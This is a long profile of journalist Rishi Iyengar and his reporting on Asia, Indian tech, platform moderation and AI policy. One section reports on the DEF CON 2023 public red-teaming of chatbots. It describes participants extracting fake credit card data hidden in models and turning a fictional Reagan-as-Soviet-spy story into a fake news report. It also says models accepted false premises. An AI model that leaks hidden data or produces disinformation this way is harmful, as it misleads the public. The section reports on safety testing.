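# Rishi Iyengar: a reporter's path from TIME and CNN Business to Foreign Policy

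## Education and reporting for TIME from Hong Kong

Rishi Iyengar is a journalist from Pune, in western India, who covers technology and geopolitics for Foreign Policy, a world affairs magazine based in Washington. His work there includes articles about governments and AI.

According to Concordia's *Rishi Iyengar*, a short professional biography, Iyengar has a bachelor's degree in political science from Fergusson College in Pune and a master's in journalism from Columbia University in New York. It also lists him as an alumnus of the Young India Fellowship, a one-year postgraduate liberal arts programme at Ashoka University, near Delhi. Concordia doesn't date the degrees, but Ashoka places him in the fellowship's class of 2012–13. In *Life after the Fellowship* (2017), an essay for the university's website, Iyengar recalled that Columbia had already accepted him and agreed to wait a year.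 That puts him in New York from the second half of 2013.

### Journalism before TIME

Iyengar says he became attached to newsrooms at 16, when he interned at the Indian Express, a national daily. At Columbia he dropped one writing class to learn video and another to learn coding. He used both skills outside his coursework on The 545, a website about India's 2014 general election. Its name is the number of seats in the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament.

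Six Indian students at Columbia built the site. Weiss (2018), in *IJNet Journalists of the Month*, names them as Aparna Alluri, Indrani Basu, Iva Dixit, Devjyot Ghoshal, Iyengar and Anand Katakam. (The profile is dated 2018, but its text dates from early 2014, soon after the site launched that February.) They published pieces of 300 to 400 words around charts and maps, and drew 42,000 page views in the first three days. One feature mapped candidates' election rallies over three or four months. The students took the rallies from candidates' websites and checked them against news reports. They then compared the map with the states that had many young voters and found that Narendra Modi, who went on to win, was courting those voters most actively. Lara Setrakian, who described the method in the World Economic Forum's *How data has changed the way we understand elections* (2014), added that the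 youth vote did not decide the result by itself. She also listed the Washington Post, the Wall Street Journal and the Hindustan Times among the outlets that drew on the site. Both writers credit the six students jointly, so Iyengar's share in any one piece is unknown.

By his account, the coding got him his first job after the master's, an internship at Newsday, a newspaper just outside New York. About a week before that internship ended, TIME offered him another in Hong Kong.

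### Two years of general news

Iyengar had never been to Hong Kong and did not speak the local language when he arrived, but he stayed for two years. His biographies do not give the dates of the posting. He mentions being tear-gassed two weeks after he arrived, and Hong Kong police used tear gas against the pro-democracy protests of late 2014, so he probably arrived around September of that year. TIME was still publishing his work in October 2016, and around the end of that year he left for Delhi and a job with CNN's business operation.

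At TIME, Iyengar covered general news from across Asia and often from further away. He did not report on technology, and most of his stories were not about India. CNN's later staff profile of him highlighted two stories from the period, one on Afghan cricket and one on the Philippine drug war. Iyengar recalled writing about politics, sports and entertainment in his own country and in others that had previously been "dots on a map" to him.

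Fortune, a business magazine that then had the same owner as TIME, republished some of Iyengar's daily output. Two lists on its site, both titled *Rishi Iyengar*, hold 21 stories from February 2016 onward. Most are quick pieces on the top news of the day, such as the refugee crisis in Europe, the Orlando nightclub shooting and Donald Trump's presidential campaign. Fortune filed only three under its Tech heading, even though a business magazine's selection would, if anything, lean toward technology.

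*Riots Hit Hong Kong at Start to Chinese New Year* (Jenkins and Iyengar, 2016), published on 9 February, is the article that most resembles local reporting. It describes a night of fighting in Mong Kok, a crowded shopping district, after hygiene officials moved against street food stalls. At least 300 people took part, some tearing bricks from the pavement, and a policeman fired two warning shots into the air. The reporters spoke to a tourist who had watched from a hotel window and to Joshua Wong, the student leader of the 2014 protests, who blamed the police. They relied on the South China Morning Post for the police side and the count of 48 injured officers.

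Iyengar also wrote pieces that needed no travel. On 4 April, Iyengar (2016) summarised the leak of 11.5 million documents from Mossack Fonseca, a Panamanian law firm that set up offshore companies, in *Everything You Need to Know About the Panama Papers*. The explainer is careful for one written within days of the release. Iyengar notes that offshore accounts are legal, gives the firm's denial at some length and ends by warning that many of the allegations were unconfirmed.

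Iyengar's technology reporting was light, as two of the three stories show. On 19 March, in *Domino's Made a Robot That Delivers Your Pizza*, Iyengar (2016) relayed an announcement from New Zealand about a four-wheeled delivery robot that could hold ten pizzas and that customers would open with a code. Most of the material came from Agence France-Presse, and the last line is a joke about tipping. The third story, from 8 February, covered an outage of the payment app Venmo after the Super Bowl. The 19 April story is closer to his later subject because it covers a government trying to steer a technology. In *The Netherlands Wants Every Car on Its Roads To Be Electric*, Iyengar (2016) reported that the lower house of the Dutch parliament had passed a motion to end sales of petrol and diesel cars from 2025. The headline goes further than the story, in which Iyengar notes that the senate had yet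 to vote and that drivers could keep the petrol and diesel cars they already had.

### "The New Great Game"

Iyengar's longer features better show what he could do with time and a travel budget. *The New Great Game* (Iyengar, 2015), published under his byline alone on 12 February 2015, is about Afghanistan's national cricket team and appeared two days before the team's first World Cup began. The title borrows the old name for the contest between Britain and Russia over Central Asia.

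Iyengar filed the story from Dubai, where Afghanistan was playing Ireland in a warm-up series. The only scene he describes at first hand is an eight-hour match that Afghanistan won. More than 200 Afghans and about 20 Irish supporters attended, and the Afghans cheered each run. The story also includes interviews with the Afghan captain, Mohammad Nabi, the bowler Hamid Hassan, the team manager, the English head coach, an Australian cricket writer and a scholar of the Taliban.

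Much of the article explains how Afghanistan, a country at war, came to have a cricket team. Afghan cricket began in Pakistan, in the refugee camps that took in more than three million people during the Soviet war, and several members of the 2015 squad had learned the game there with tennis balls. Afghans founded a cricket federation in 1995. The Taliban banned most recreation and, though they allowed cricket, did not support it. The sport spread only after their defeat in 2001. The players who came home had one place to practise, a rough park in central Kabul where football matches kept interrupting them. From 2008 the team climbed through the lower divisions of world cricket, winning tournaments in Jersey, Tanzania and Argentina, and then missed the 2011 World Cup by one place.

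Iyengar also reported on how Afghan cricket was funded. The government, the International Cricket Council and sponsors paid for the team, and foreign states paid for grounds. American aid helped build the stadium in Kabul, India gave a million dollars for one in Kandahar, a Taliban stronghold, and Germany was helping with another in Khost.

Iyengar's main claim is that cricket had become one of the few things Afghans shared across tribe and politics. Nabi told him that even the Taliban supported the team. The scholar Hassan Abbas agreed and attributed this to self-interest, since a movement that wanted to look like part of Afghan society could not risk opposing the national craze. The point about the Taliban is the best-supported part of the argument. The broader claim of unity rests on players, officials and fans who had gathered in Dubai for the cricket and had every reason to believe it.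 Iyengar cites no survey and quotes no villagers in Afghanistan. He qualifies the claim near the end, noting that Afghanistan was too dangerous to host international matches, that ethnic division was weakening the government, and that Abbas expected the hard-liners to gain power.

### "The Killing Season"

Iyengar has called his story on the Philippines "the story of a lifetime". It covered the campaign against illegal drugs that Rodrigo Duterte began when he became president on 30 June 2016. Police and unidentified gunmen killed thousands of people in the campaign's first weeks.

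TIME published the story in three forms in under two months. A long online article, *The Killing Time*, appeared on its website in late August (TIME, 2016). A shorter, updated text followed in mid-September and was the cover story of the Asia edition, in an issue that SAYS's *Duterte’s War On Drugs Featured On TIME Magazine* dates to 26 September. The third was a four-page piece in the 10 October issue, which a library catalogue lists as *The Killing Season Inside Philippine President Rodrigo Duterte's War on Drugs* (Iyengar, Dela Cruz and Royandoyan, 2016). The catalogue names all three journalists as authors, but in September TIME had given the byline to Iyengar, in Manila, and credited Kimberly Dela Cruz and Ramon Royandoyan with additional reporting. The catalogue's summary of the October piece has the same opening and death toll as the September text, so the two are probably very close.

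All the versions open with Restituto Castro, a 46-year-old hotel chauffeur and father of four. At about 11 p.m. on 25 July, Castro got an anonymous text message calling him to a street corner in northern Manila, where someone shot him in the back of the head. Hours earlier, Duterte had promised in a speech to put every drug pusher in jail or "below the ground". Castro was too poor to buy his own methamphetamine, so he fetched it for friends in return for a little of theirs. He had told his family that this errand would be his last.

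Iyengar then reports that the national police chief, Ronald dela Rosa, told the Senate in August that his officers had killed 712 people in seven weeks and that vigilantes had killed another 1,067. By 14 September the police figure had risen to 1,506, out of more than 3,000 dead. Officials denied that the state was responsible for the other deaths, and the police maintained that they fired only in self-defence. At two in the morning, outside a house where police had just shot her neighbour, a woman told Iyengar that people were dying without a fight.

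The August version gives the fuller account of how the campaign worked. Police drew up lists of suspected users and dealers and sent them to the *barangays*, the smallest units of local government. Community leaders were pressured to endorse the lists and add names. There was little or no checking, so anyone with a grudge could get a neighbour listed. A person on a list could hide and risk murder, wait for a police raid, or surrender and sign a promise to stay clean. More than half a million people had surrendered by late August and more than 700,000 by mid-September, but rehabilitation centres had places for only a few thousand. Many of the rest went to jail. At one jail in Las Piñas, in the south of the capital, Iyengar's team estimated that about 50 men shared a cell three metres square.

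He also tested Duterte's claim that crime had become a national emergency. Filipinos reported 52,798 robberies in 2014, about as many as people in Costa Rica, which has less than a twentieth of the population. Amphetamine use had peaked at 2.35% of adults, compared with 2.20% in the United States. Iyengar concluded that official data showed no social breakdown that could account for 36 killings a day. His argument is broadly sound, but parts of it are weak. He concedes that many crimes go unreported, and reporting rates can differ greatly between countries. Murder is harder to hide, and the Philippine murder rate of 9 per 100,000 people was more than double the American one. His comparison of gun ownership gives a rate of 4.7 guns per 100,000 people, which would mean fewer than 5,000 privately owned guns in the whole country. The figure is almost certainly per 100 people.

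The September text drops most of these statistics and changes the emphasis. It cites the US State Department's finding that the Philippines had the highest rate of methamphetamine abuse in East Asia, and acknowledges that Duterte's focus on drugs had struck a chord "with reason". In August, Iyengar wrote in places like a columnist, calling drug users the nation's latest scapegoat and remarking that Duterte might as well have worn military fatigues as he read out the names of accused officials on television. The magazine version omits those lines but adds one about the "wanton ferocity" of Duterte's war, which is not neutral either. It is unknown whether Iyengar or an editor made the cuts. The shorter text is better reporting, because the case against Duterte now rests almost wholly on the president's own words, the police figures and the witnesses.

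Both versions cover the campaign's supporters, who were the majority. A poll taken a week after Duterte took office found that 91% of Filipinos had a high degree of trust in him, and a Manila resident told TIME that the dead were "the dirt of society". The September version also covers diplomacy. Barack Obama had cancelled a formal meeting after Duterte insulted him. On 13 September, Duterte announced an end to joint patrols with the United States in the South China Sea and told his military to buy equipment from China and Russia. Carl Thayer, an Australian specialist on the region, told TIME that neither government could risk a real break because each needed the other against China.

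The cover photograph showed the body of an alleged dealer with packing tape wound around the face. The Manila news site Philstar reported on the issue in *Duterte’s drug war on Time magazine cover* (2016) and noted that Iyengar had quoted both supporters and critics of the government. TIME later reviewed a National Geographic film on the same killings, by which time the death toll had passed 7,000. The film moves from a crime scene to a wake to a rehabilitation centre, and the reviewer observed that it roughly followed the path of *The Killing Time*.

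## CNN Business: India editor in New Delhi, then technology writer in San Francisco

In the autumn of 2016, Iyengar moved to CNNMoney, CNN's business news operation, which became CNN Business in late 2018. CNN planned for him to spend a few days at its Hong Kong bureau from 29 September before going to New Delhi, according to the hiring notice in Talking Biz News, a business journalism trade site. He started in New Delhi as India editor on 17 October, according to BestMediaInfo's *Rishi Iyengar joins CNNMoney as India Editor* (2016). The Philippine story in TIME's 10 October issue therefore came out after he had changed employers.

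Iyengar, whose last big story had been about police killings, succeeded Charles Riley as India editor. Riley went to London to lead CNNMoney's team in Europe. In February, CNN (2016) had announced an international expansion of CNNMoney, with additional staff in London, Dubai, New Delhi and Hong Kong. Iyengar's job was to report the main economic stories and develop new coverage from India. Mark Thompson, CNNMoney's international managing editor, explained the interest in India by calling it the world's fastest-growing big economy, and CNN described the country as a bright spot.

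Iyengar transferred to San Francisco in 2019. Talking Biz News reported that he was joining the technology team there, and its report on his departure for Foreign Policy gave the year of the transfer. The month is unknown, so he spent between two and a little over three years in New Delhi and at least three in San Francisco, which fits the six years at CNN in Concordia's biography.

According to CNN's staff profile, Iyengar covered India's economy and "the companies looking to cash in on it" in New Delhi, then "technology and its impact on the world" in San Francisco. A copy of the profile archived in September 2023, months after he had left, still listed him as writing for CNN Business in San Francisco.

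### American companies and the Indian internet

Iyengar's New Delhi job was officially about the economy, but some of the biggest business news in India was about the internet. In May 2018, Walmart agreed to pay $16 billion for 77% of Flipkart, India's leading online retailer. CNNMoney reported that Walmart had been trying to break into India for years and that local rules had confined it to wholesale. Roush (2018), in *Coverage*, quotes the story without naming the reporter, so it shows what Iyengar's beat included but doesn't establish that he wrote the story.

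Iyengar wrote a special report on India's place in the technology industry, the first article CNN had published in Hindi. It probably dates from late 2018 or 2019, because it appeared under the CNN Business name and put the number of internet users in India at more than 500 million, whereas CNN stories from early 2021 put it at over 700 million. Iyengar also wrote that India had more people offline than any other country. Technology companies were struggling in China, Brazil and across Africa, and he presented India as the biggest opportunity they had left.

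For the report, CNN interviewed policy advisers and representatives of Google, Netflix and Paytm, an Indian payments company. The companies had an interest in talking up the market. Iyengar covered how Indian customers were changing the companies' products and how the global companies were competing with homegrown rivals such as the taxi app Ola, the streaming service Hotstar and Flipkart, though Flipkart was no longer fully homegrown once Walmart owned most of it.

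By early 2021 Iyengar was in San Francisco. A CNN Business (2021) profile of Mukesh Ambani, India's richest man, described how Silicon Valley had put billions of dollars into a single Indian company. The copy on a Tufts University website has no byline, so Iyengar's authorship is unconfirmed, but the profile covers the same subject as his special report.

Ambani had inherited an oil and petrochemicals business. In September 2016, a month before Iyengar reached New Delhi, Ambani launched a mobile network called Jio and gave every new customer six months of free 4G internet. Millions signed up, and rival networks had to cut their prices. Among the companies hurt was his younger brother Anil's telecoms company, which announced in late 2017 that it would sell most of its assets to Jio. India had fewer than 350 million internet users when Jio launched and 750 million by the time of the profile,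 about 400 million of them Jio customers. Between March and November 2020, Ambani raised more than $27 billion for Jio and his retail business, including $5.7 billion from Facebook and $4.5 billion from Google.

Ajit Mohan, Facebook's head in India, told CNN Business that Facebook invested in Jio because Jio had brought the country online and the two companies shared a vision. Paranjoy Guha Thakurta, a journalist who co-wrote a critical book about the Ambani family, saw the investments in Jio partly as "a political insurance of sorts". The government had blocked Facebook's plan for free internet access, changed the rules on how companies store data and shut out Chinese apps. Ambani, a vocal supporter of Prime Minister Narendra Modi, had gained from many of these decisions. Mohan denied that regulation had anything to do with Facebook's investment.

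Thakurta's explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is circumstantial. The government's record shows why an American company might want a well-connected Indian partner, but nobody from inside Facebook or Google supports his claim that they invested for that reason. Ambani declined several requests for an interview.

Ravi Shankar Chaturvedi, a researcher at Tufts, thought Jio would find it hard to expand abroad. Google had its search engine and Facebook its social networks, but he could not name a technology in which Jio led the world. He thought Jio dominated because it was in India, with help from rules that favoured Indian companies.

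Some of the plans in the profile were later delayed or failed. Ambani promised 5G for the second half of 2021, but Jio launched it in October 2022. His planned $3.3 billion purchase of Future Retail, a rival chain, failed in 2022 after a long legal fight with Amazon.

### Twitter and the Modi government

The Indian government is mostly in the background of the Ambani profile, making rules that help some companies and hurt others. In February 2021, after farmers had protested for months against new agricultural laws, the government confronted a US platform directly, ordering Twitter to block hundreds of accounts. Twitter suspended many of them, including a prominent magazine's account and a pro-farmer account with more than 200,000 followers, then restored them within hours after a public outcry. The IT ministry responded with a notice that, according to BuzzFeed News, threatened Twitter's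 employees with up to seven years in jail.

On 10 February, Twitter announced a compromise. It had taken some action against more than 500 accounts and hidden others from users in India. But it would not act against journalists, news organisations, activists or politicians, because it did not believe Indian law allowed the government to demand this.

KTVZ, a local television station in Oregon, republished CNN's account of the dispute on its website as *Twitter is stuck between a rock and a hard place in India*. The copy credits two CNN colleagues with contributing but doesn't name the main writer. Iyengar, a former India editor on the technology team, would have been a natural choice, but that is only a guess.

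The story is about Twitter's lack of good options. Jillian York of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, thought that refusing the orders could put Twitter's staff in India at risk and might lead the government to block the service. Refusing might then be morally right and still hurt Indians who relied on social media to get news out. David Kaye, a law professor and former UN expert on free expression, asked whether Twitter could judge Indian posts in context, as it had recently done with Donald Trump's. He thought Modi also had something to lose if he seemed unable to tolerate protest.

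CNN took the government's side from its official statement. The government had objected to hashtags containing the phrase "farmer genocide" and to accounts that it linked to separatists and Pakistan. It argued that free expression "is not absolute". The two sides disagreed about what Indian law allowed, but CNN quoted no Indian lawyer on the question, nor did it quote any protesters.

CNN judged that Twitter appeared, for now, to be resisting the Indian government's order. Elegant (2021) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the same day's events in Fortune's *Twitter relents in its standoff with Indian government over farmer protest tweets*. Elegant's reading seems more accurate. Twitter had protected some important categories of user, but it had acted on hundreds of accounts, and the government itself acknowledged that the company had complied with substantial parts of the order.

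On 25 February 2021, the Indian government gave itself more power by announcing rules that required platforms to remove content quickly once the authorities deemed it unlawful, according to the Los Angeles Times' *After spats with Rihanna and Twitter, India rolls out new rules* (2021). In April 2026, it was proposing to go further. Human Rights Watch (2026) warned that companies would probably censor legitimate posts because they faced shorter deadlines and could lose their safe harbour, which protects them from liability for what their users write.

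### Facebook's language gaps

On 26 October 2021, Iyengar reported in *Facebook has language blind spots around the world* that the company was poorly equipped to find hate speech and misinformation in languages other than English. The story uses India, once his whole beat, as one example alongside Afghanistan, Ethiopia and the Arab world.

The material came from Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee who had disclosed internal documents to the US financial regulator. Her lawyers gave Congress redacted copies, which CNN and 16 other American news organisations reviewed. Iyengar acknowledged that the Wall Street Journal had already reported some of the language problems. He used the documents to show how the same weakness recurred at different stages of Facebook's moderation.

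Users can report a post themselves only if they understand the form. In January 2021, seven months before the Taliban took Kabul, a Facebook researcher noted that the company had translated only a few of the categories for reporting hate speech into Pashto, one of Afghanistan's main languages, and that the translation of "hate speech" itself seemed to be wrong. The instructions in Dari, another Afghan language, were about as bad.

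Facebook also used AI to find harmful posts. It relied on classifiers, programs that learn from examples to sort posts into categories such as hate speech, and they have to learn each language. (Iyengar mistakenly uses the word for the sample phrases.) In a presentation on anti-Muslim hate speech in India, Facebook's researchers wrote that the company lacked classifiers for Hindi and Bengali, so "much of this content is never flagged or actioned". More than 600 million Indians speak one of the two. A spokesperson told CNN that Facebook had added a Hindi classifier in 2018 and a Bengali one in 2020. Iyengar doesn't date the presentation, so readers can't tell whether the researchers wrote it before the classifiers existed or found them inadequate afterwards.

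The human reviewers had similar trouble. Facebook supported more than 100 languages, but its reviewers, about 15,000 people, worked in just over 70. Arabic was one of them, but its dialects differ so much that a Moroccan reviewer may not understand a post from Libya or Algeria. Contractors ran Facebook's main offices for Arabic, in Casablanca and in Essen, Germany, and hired locally because of visa problems. An internal survey indicated that the Casablanca staff could handle every dialect, but a Facebook researcher wrote, "This cannot be the case." The researcher also noted that the company classed nearly every Arab country as "At Risk", its internal label for volatile places.

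Haugen told the news organisations that Facebook usually added a language "under crisis conditions". Evelyn Douek, who studied online speech regulation at Columbia University and was the story's main outside expert, made a similar criticism. She told CNN that companies could train their AI and translate their rules before entering a market, but tended to do so only once problems appeared. She also said that all the big platforms underinvested abroad, but acknowledged that most published little data on it. The documents do not establish this comparison, which is her informed judgement.

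Facebook replied that it had spent $13 billion on safety since 2016 and had added moderators in 12 new languages that year. Iyengar compared the $13 billion with Facebook's 2020 revenue of more than $85 billion. The comparison is a little awkward because it sets about five years of spending against one year of revenue. Spread evenly, the spending comes to roughly $2.6 billion a year, which would have made his point more strongly.

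The evidence for the gaps is strong because it comes from Facebook's own staff, who had no reason to make the company look worse than it was. The story offers much less evidence of the consequences. Iyengar writes that the failures could expose people to violence, but he does not trace any attack to a post that Facebook missed. He also does not quote users or moderators in the countries concerned.

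AI matters in the Facebook story mainly because the company relied on it to police speech but had not prepared it for many of the places where Facebook operated. AI does not come up in the Ambani profile or the Twitter story. Governments play a smaller part in the Facebook story than in the Twitter dispute, and the responsibility falls mostly on the company.

Facebook's parent company renamed itself Meta two days after the story appeared, and complaints about its moderation in languages other than English continued. In a Poynter (2025) commentary, a writer who had spent six years countering false stories in Africa reported that Meta's filters and moderators still often fell short in those languages. One example was Amharic posts falsely claiming that Ethiopian troops had seized the Eritrean port of Assab. Facebook had listed Amharic as a priority language in the first half of 2021.

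## Technology and AI reporting at Foreign Policy from late 2022

In 2022, Iyengar left CNN to become a staff reporter at Foreign Policy. Talking Biz News announced that he would move to the magazine's Washington office by the end of the year and cover "the intersection of cybersecurity, technology and geopolitics". The announcement's exact date is unconfirmed, but the year is fairly certain because Foreign Policy was publishing him by late January 2023.

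The beat covers what governments do with technology and to the companies that make it, such as ordering a website to take down a film, writing rules for AI or stopping their companies from selling advanced chips to a rival country. Iyengar more often started from the government in these stories, whereas at CNN he had mostly started from a company and treated governments as one of its problems.

### Modi and the American platforms

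*Modi Is Muzzling Big Tech*, an early article for Foreign Policy, returned to the Indian government's power over American platforms, the subject of the 2021 Twitter dispute. It appeared in late January 2023, days after India banned a BBC documentary that dealt with Narendra Modi's role in the 2002 religious riots in Gujarat, the state he then led. A team of investigators appointed by India's Supreme Court had cleared Modi in 2012. The government used emergency powers in its 2021 internet rules to order YouTube and Twitter to remove links to the film, and one of its advisers said both had complied.

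Iyengar argues that Modi, after years of courting Silicon Valley, was trying to control its companies. The government had leverage because India had more than 800 million internet users and because it could threaten the companies' local employees with jail. A week before the article appeared, the government proposed requiring platforms to remove anything that its Press Information Bureau identified as false. The Editors Guild of India called the proposal censorship.

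WhatsApp had sued the Indian government over the 2021 rules and refused to break its encryption to trace users. Twitter sued in 2022 over orders to block content. Twitter had fewer Indian users than its rivals, but politicians and journalists relied on it, and India sent it more legal demands aimed at verified journalists and news outlets than any other country did.

However, Twitter quickly gave in over the documentary, and Iyengar suggests this may have been because of Elon Musk, who had bought the company three months earlier. Musk had defined free speech as whatever "matches the law" and had cut most of Twitter's staff in India. When asked about the blocked links, he tweeted that it was the first he had heard of them.

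The explanation is plausible, but nobody at Twitter confirmed it, and the company had also partly complied with the government in 2021, under its previous owners. Iyengar describes that dispute only as a refusal to remove journalists and activists. YouTube's blocking of the film is weaker evidence of government pressure. A spokesperson told him that YouTube had acted on a copyright claim by the BBC, and would not confirm whether the government had asked for the block. He also thought Modi might find Twitter "far more compliant" in future. An Indian court dismissed Twitter's lawsuit in June 2023, but the company, by then renamed X, sued the government again in 2025.

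Iyengar also explains why Modi might hold back. Modi had built his popularity partly on Facebook, Twitter and Instagram, and he wanted India to look open to business while it held the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies. Bhaskar Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University, told Iyengar that switching off social media would be "a gigantic reversal".

The article is more openly interpretive than CNN's coverage of the 2021 dispute. Iyengar refers in his own voice to the government's "apparent willingness to bully" Twitter. He interviewed digital rights advocates and academics but quotes no official defending the ban, while CNN at least set out the government's case.

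### Rules for AI

In May 2023, Iyengar reported on governments' attempts to control AI in *The Global Race to Regulate AI*. He wrote that the technology could transform economies and societies, "not necessarily for the better", and that it "presents an unprecedented challenge". That November, Chloe Hadavas, a senior editor at the magazine, quoted the passage in *Why It's So Hard to Regulate AI*, a selection of articles from Foreign Policy's archive.

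This is one of the few judgements on AI that Iyengar has made in his own voice, and it is modest. He thinks AI is powerful, that it might do harm and that governments will find it unusually hard to regulate. Someone who wanted strict rules could agree with all of that, and so could someone who expected rules to fail. Hadavas's summaries of the five articles she selected also reflect the difference between his work and an opinion column, using "reports" for Iyengar and "write" for the other authors.

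By mid-2023, China and Europe had moved first to regulate AI, according to the Milken Institute's *Tech Regulation Digest*, while American regulators and companies had been discussing a framework for months without producing anything concrete. On 16 May, Sam Altman, the head of ChatGPT maker OpenAI, testified about AI before a US Senate subcommittee. Iyengar's article had a joking subheading that the regulation was real, "or might be", which fit the United States best.

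The European Union approved its AI Act in 2024, and South Korea's parliament passed an AI law the same year, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *How Leaders in the Global South Can Devise AI Regulation*. *At the UN and in Washington, Leaders Clash on Approach to AI* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Altman and other AI executives addressed the UN Security Council in September 2026.

### Breaking chatbots at DEF CON

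In August 2023, Iyengar attended DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas, where eight AI companies let the public red-team their large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Red-teaming means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its faults before someone hostile does, and AI companies usually do it in private. Alan Mislove, a White House science official, described the event as the first public assessment of its kind for such models in *Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (Mislove, 2023). On 3 April 2024, the day the organisers published the results, Iyengar reported them in *What an Effort to Hack Chatbots Says About AI Safety* (Iyengar, 2024).

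The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Hugging Face, Nvidia, Stability AI and Cohere. Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that helped run the event, analysed the results for factual accuracy, bias, misdirection and cybersecurity with researchers from Google and Cohere. Participants got chatbots to give wrong answers to maths problems, invent places and reveal fake credit card details that the organisers had hidden in the system.

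Iyengar focuses mostly on how easily a user can cause a failure by accident. People are more conversational with a chatbot than with a search engine, and their questions often contain assumptions. The researchers found that the models' helpfulness often led them to accept a false assumption and build on it. One user asked how Qatar's position as the world's biggest iron producer affected the world economy. The chatbot replied that Qatar led the world because of its large reserves of high-quality ore, although it is not among the top producers.

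The same weakness helps people who mean to cause trouble. One participant asked the chatbot for a story about Ronald Reagan's life as a Soviet spy, then had it rewrite the story as a news report. At a second exercise, in January 2024, journalists, experts and state election officials tested several models on questions about that year's US presidential election. Foreign Policy attended, and Iyengar reported that the models had similar problems with accuracy.

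Iyengar's examples are clear, but they don't show how often the chatbots failed. He gives no success rates and doesn't compare the companies. He discloses that two of the eight firms helped analyse the results, but quotes no independent researcher on whether this matters. He does report the organisers' caveats, including that the exercise covered only text and that public red-teaming could not replace other safety measures.

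Writing about the 2024 elections, Iyengar says that AI's potential to spread misinformation and hate speech was "growing exponentially". This is a stronger claim than his 2023 remark, and he offers no measurement to support it.

Red-teaming was also government policy by then. More than a dozen AI companies had voluntarily promised the White House that they would red-team their models before release, and President Biden's executive order of October 2023 contained similar directives. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

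### Chips and competition with China

Iyengar also covered people who saw AI mainly as a contest with China. A mid-2024 version of his Foreign Policy staff page lists an article illustrated with an image of a panel at the Hill and Valley Forum, a meeting of technology executives and politicians at the US Capitol. The article, whose title is unconfirmed, probably appeared in early May 2024, since the forum took place on 1 May. The panelists were Jacob Helberg, an adviser to the head of the defence software company Palantir; Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist; and Todd Young, a Republican senator.

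The forum was about AI security. The Washington Times (2024) reported beforehand that CIA and Department of Homeland Security officials would join a session on America's readiness for "an AI Pearl Harbor". Helberg, who also helped organise the forum, argued that the United States was in an AI race with China and could not treat national security as an afterthought. Defence technology companies taking part, such as Palantir and Anduril, stood to win contracts if the US government agreed with him.

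The main American tool in this race is the export control, which stops companies from selling certain goods to certain foreign buyers without a government licence. In October 2022, shortly before Iyengar moved to Washington, the Biden administration restricted sales to China of some advanced chips, some computers containing them and chipmaking equipment. One aim was to hold back Chinese AI and supercomputing, according to *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, published by CSIS, a Washington think tank. Congress was still trying to close gaps in the controls in 2026, when WiredGov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* described a bill that would make companies verify that AI chips stay in authorised locations.

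Taiwan matters to both sides because Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the world's most advanced chips there. Iyengar probably wrote Foreign Policy's *The Chipmaking World Hedges Its Taiwan Bets*, published on 11 April 2024. His staff page lists an article, illustrated with a photograph of a TSMC plant, just after his pieces from the first week of April, which fits that date.

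The article appeared a week after a 7.4-magnitude earthquake, Taiwan's strongest in 25 years, and presents the quake as a reminder that China is not the only threat to the island's chip industry. TSMC told the magazine that its equipment had largely recovered by 5 April, apart from some production lines in the worst-hit areas, and that more than 70% of the recovery came within ten hours. The quake showed how much the world depends on one earthquake-prone island for chips, but also how quickly the island's factories could restart.

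Governments had already begun paying companies to build elsewhere. In Foreign Policy's *Everyone Wants a Chip Factory*, published in February 2024, a semiconductor executive explained that a factory in America or Europe could compete only if subsidies closed the cost gap. The United States and the European Union had each passed a "chips act" to provide those subsidies. It is unknown whether Iyengar wrote this article.

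### A profile of India's foreign minister

Iyengar's longest piece on India from this period, *Modi's Messenger to the World* (5 April 2024), has little to do with technology. It profiles S. Jaishankar, the career diplomat whom Modi made external affairs minister in 2019. Foreign Policy also printed it in its spring issue as *The True Believer* (Iyengar and Gramer, 2024). A library catalogue lists Robbie Gramer as co-author, but the online version credits him only with contributing reporting.

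Jaishankar and Modi met in Beijing in 2011, when Jaishankar was India's ambassador there and Modi, then running Gujarat, came looking for Chinese investment. Jaishankar moved to Washington as ambassador in late 2013. The United States had revoked Modi's visa in 2005 over the Gujarat riots, but it welcomed him back once he became prime minister in 2014, and Jaishankar helped arrange his rally at Madison Square Garden. Four months later, days before Jaishankar was due to retire, Modi promoted him to head the foreign service. In 2019 Jaishankar became the second former foreign service officer to serve as external affairs minister.

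Iyengar argues that Jaishankar changed the style of Indian diplomacy more than its substance. Jaishankar spars in public with Western politicians and journalists. He defended India's purchases of Russian oil by telling Europe to stop assuming that its problems were the world's. But India's closeness to Russia dates from the Cold War, and its relations with the United States had been improving since 2000. "I actually see more continuity than I do change," Shivshankar Menon, who was national security adviser under the previous government, told Iyengar. The clearest exception was the Middle East, where Modi had built much closer ties with Israel, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

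Jaishankar did not respond to several interview requests, so Iyengar turned to his two books, *The India Way* (2020) and *Why Bharat Matters* (2024). Bharat is the traditional Sanskrit name for India, and Modi's government uses it to mean the real, mostly rural nation, as opposed to an English-speaking elite. Iyengar noticed that most chapters of the second book use "India" almost throughout and introduce "Bharat" at the end, often in the last sentence. Jaishankar also draws lessons in statecraft from Hindu epics. He praises the victorious brothers of the *Mahabharata* for their ability to "shape and control the narrative", and Iyengar thinks Jaishankar was doing something similar for Modi.

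Iyengar suggests that Western governments put up with Jaishankar's bluntness because they wanted India as a partner, and that it was popular at home, where videos of him putting down foreign reporters spread widely on social media. Ashley Tellis, who had negotiated with Jaishankar over a nuclear agreement in 2005, also thought that domestic politics had shaped his behaviour abroad.

The profile covers Jaishankar's career and ideas well but his critics' views less well. Iyengar writes about violence against Muslims and reports that a Foreign Policy journalist had asked Jaishankar about extremism in India. "Some of it may be true. Some of it may be politics," Jaishankar replied. But most of the named interviewees were former officials or foreign policy experts, several of whom admired Jaishankar, and Iyengar quotes no opposition politician and no Indian Muslim. He also relied on opinion polls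 that projected Modi's party would match or beat the 303 seats it won in 2019. The party won 240 and lost its majority, though Modi stayed in power with coalition partners and kept Jaishankar as minister.

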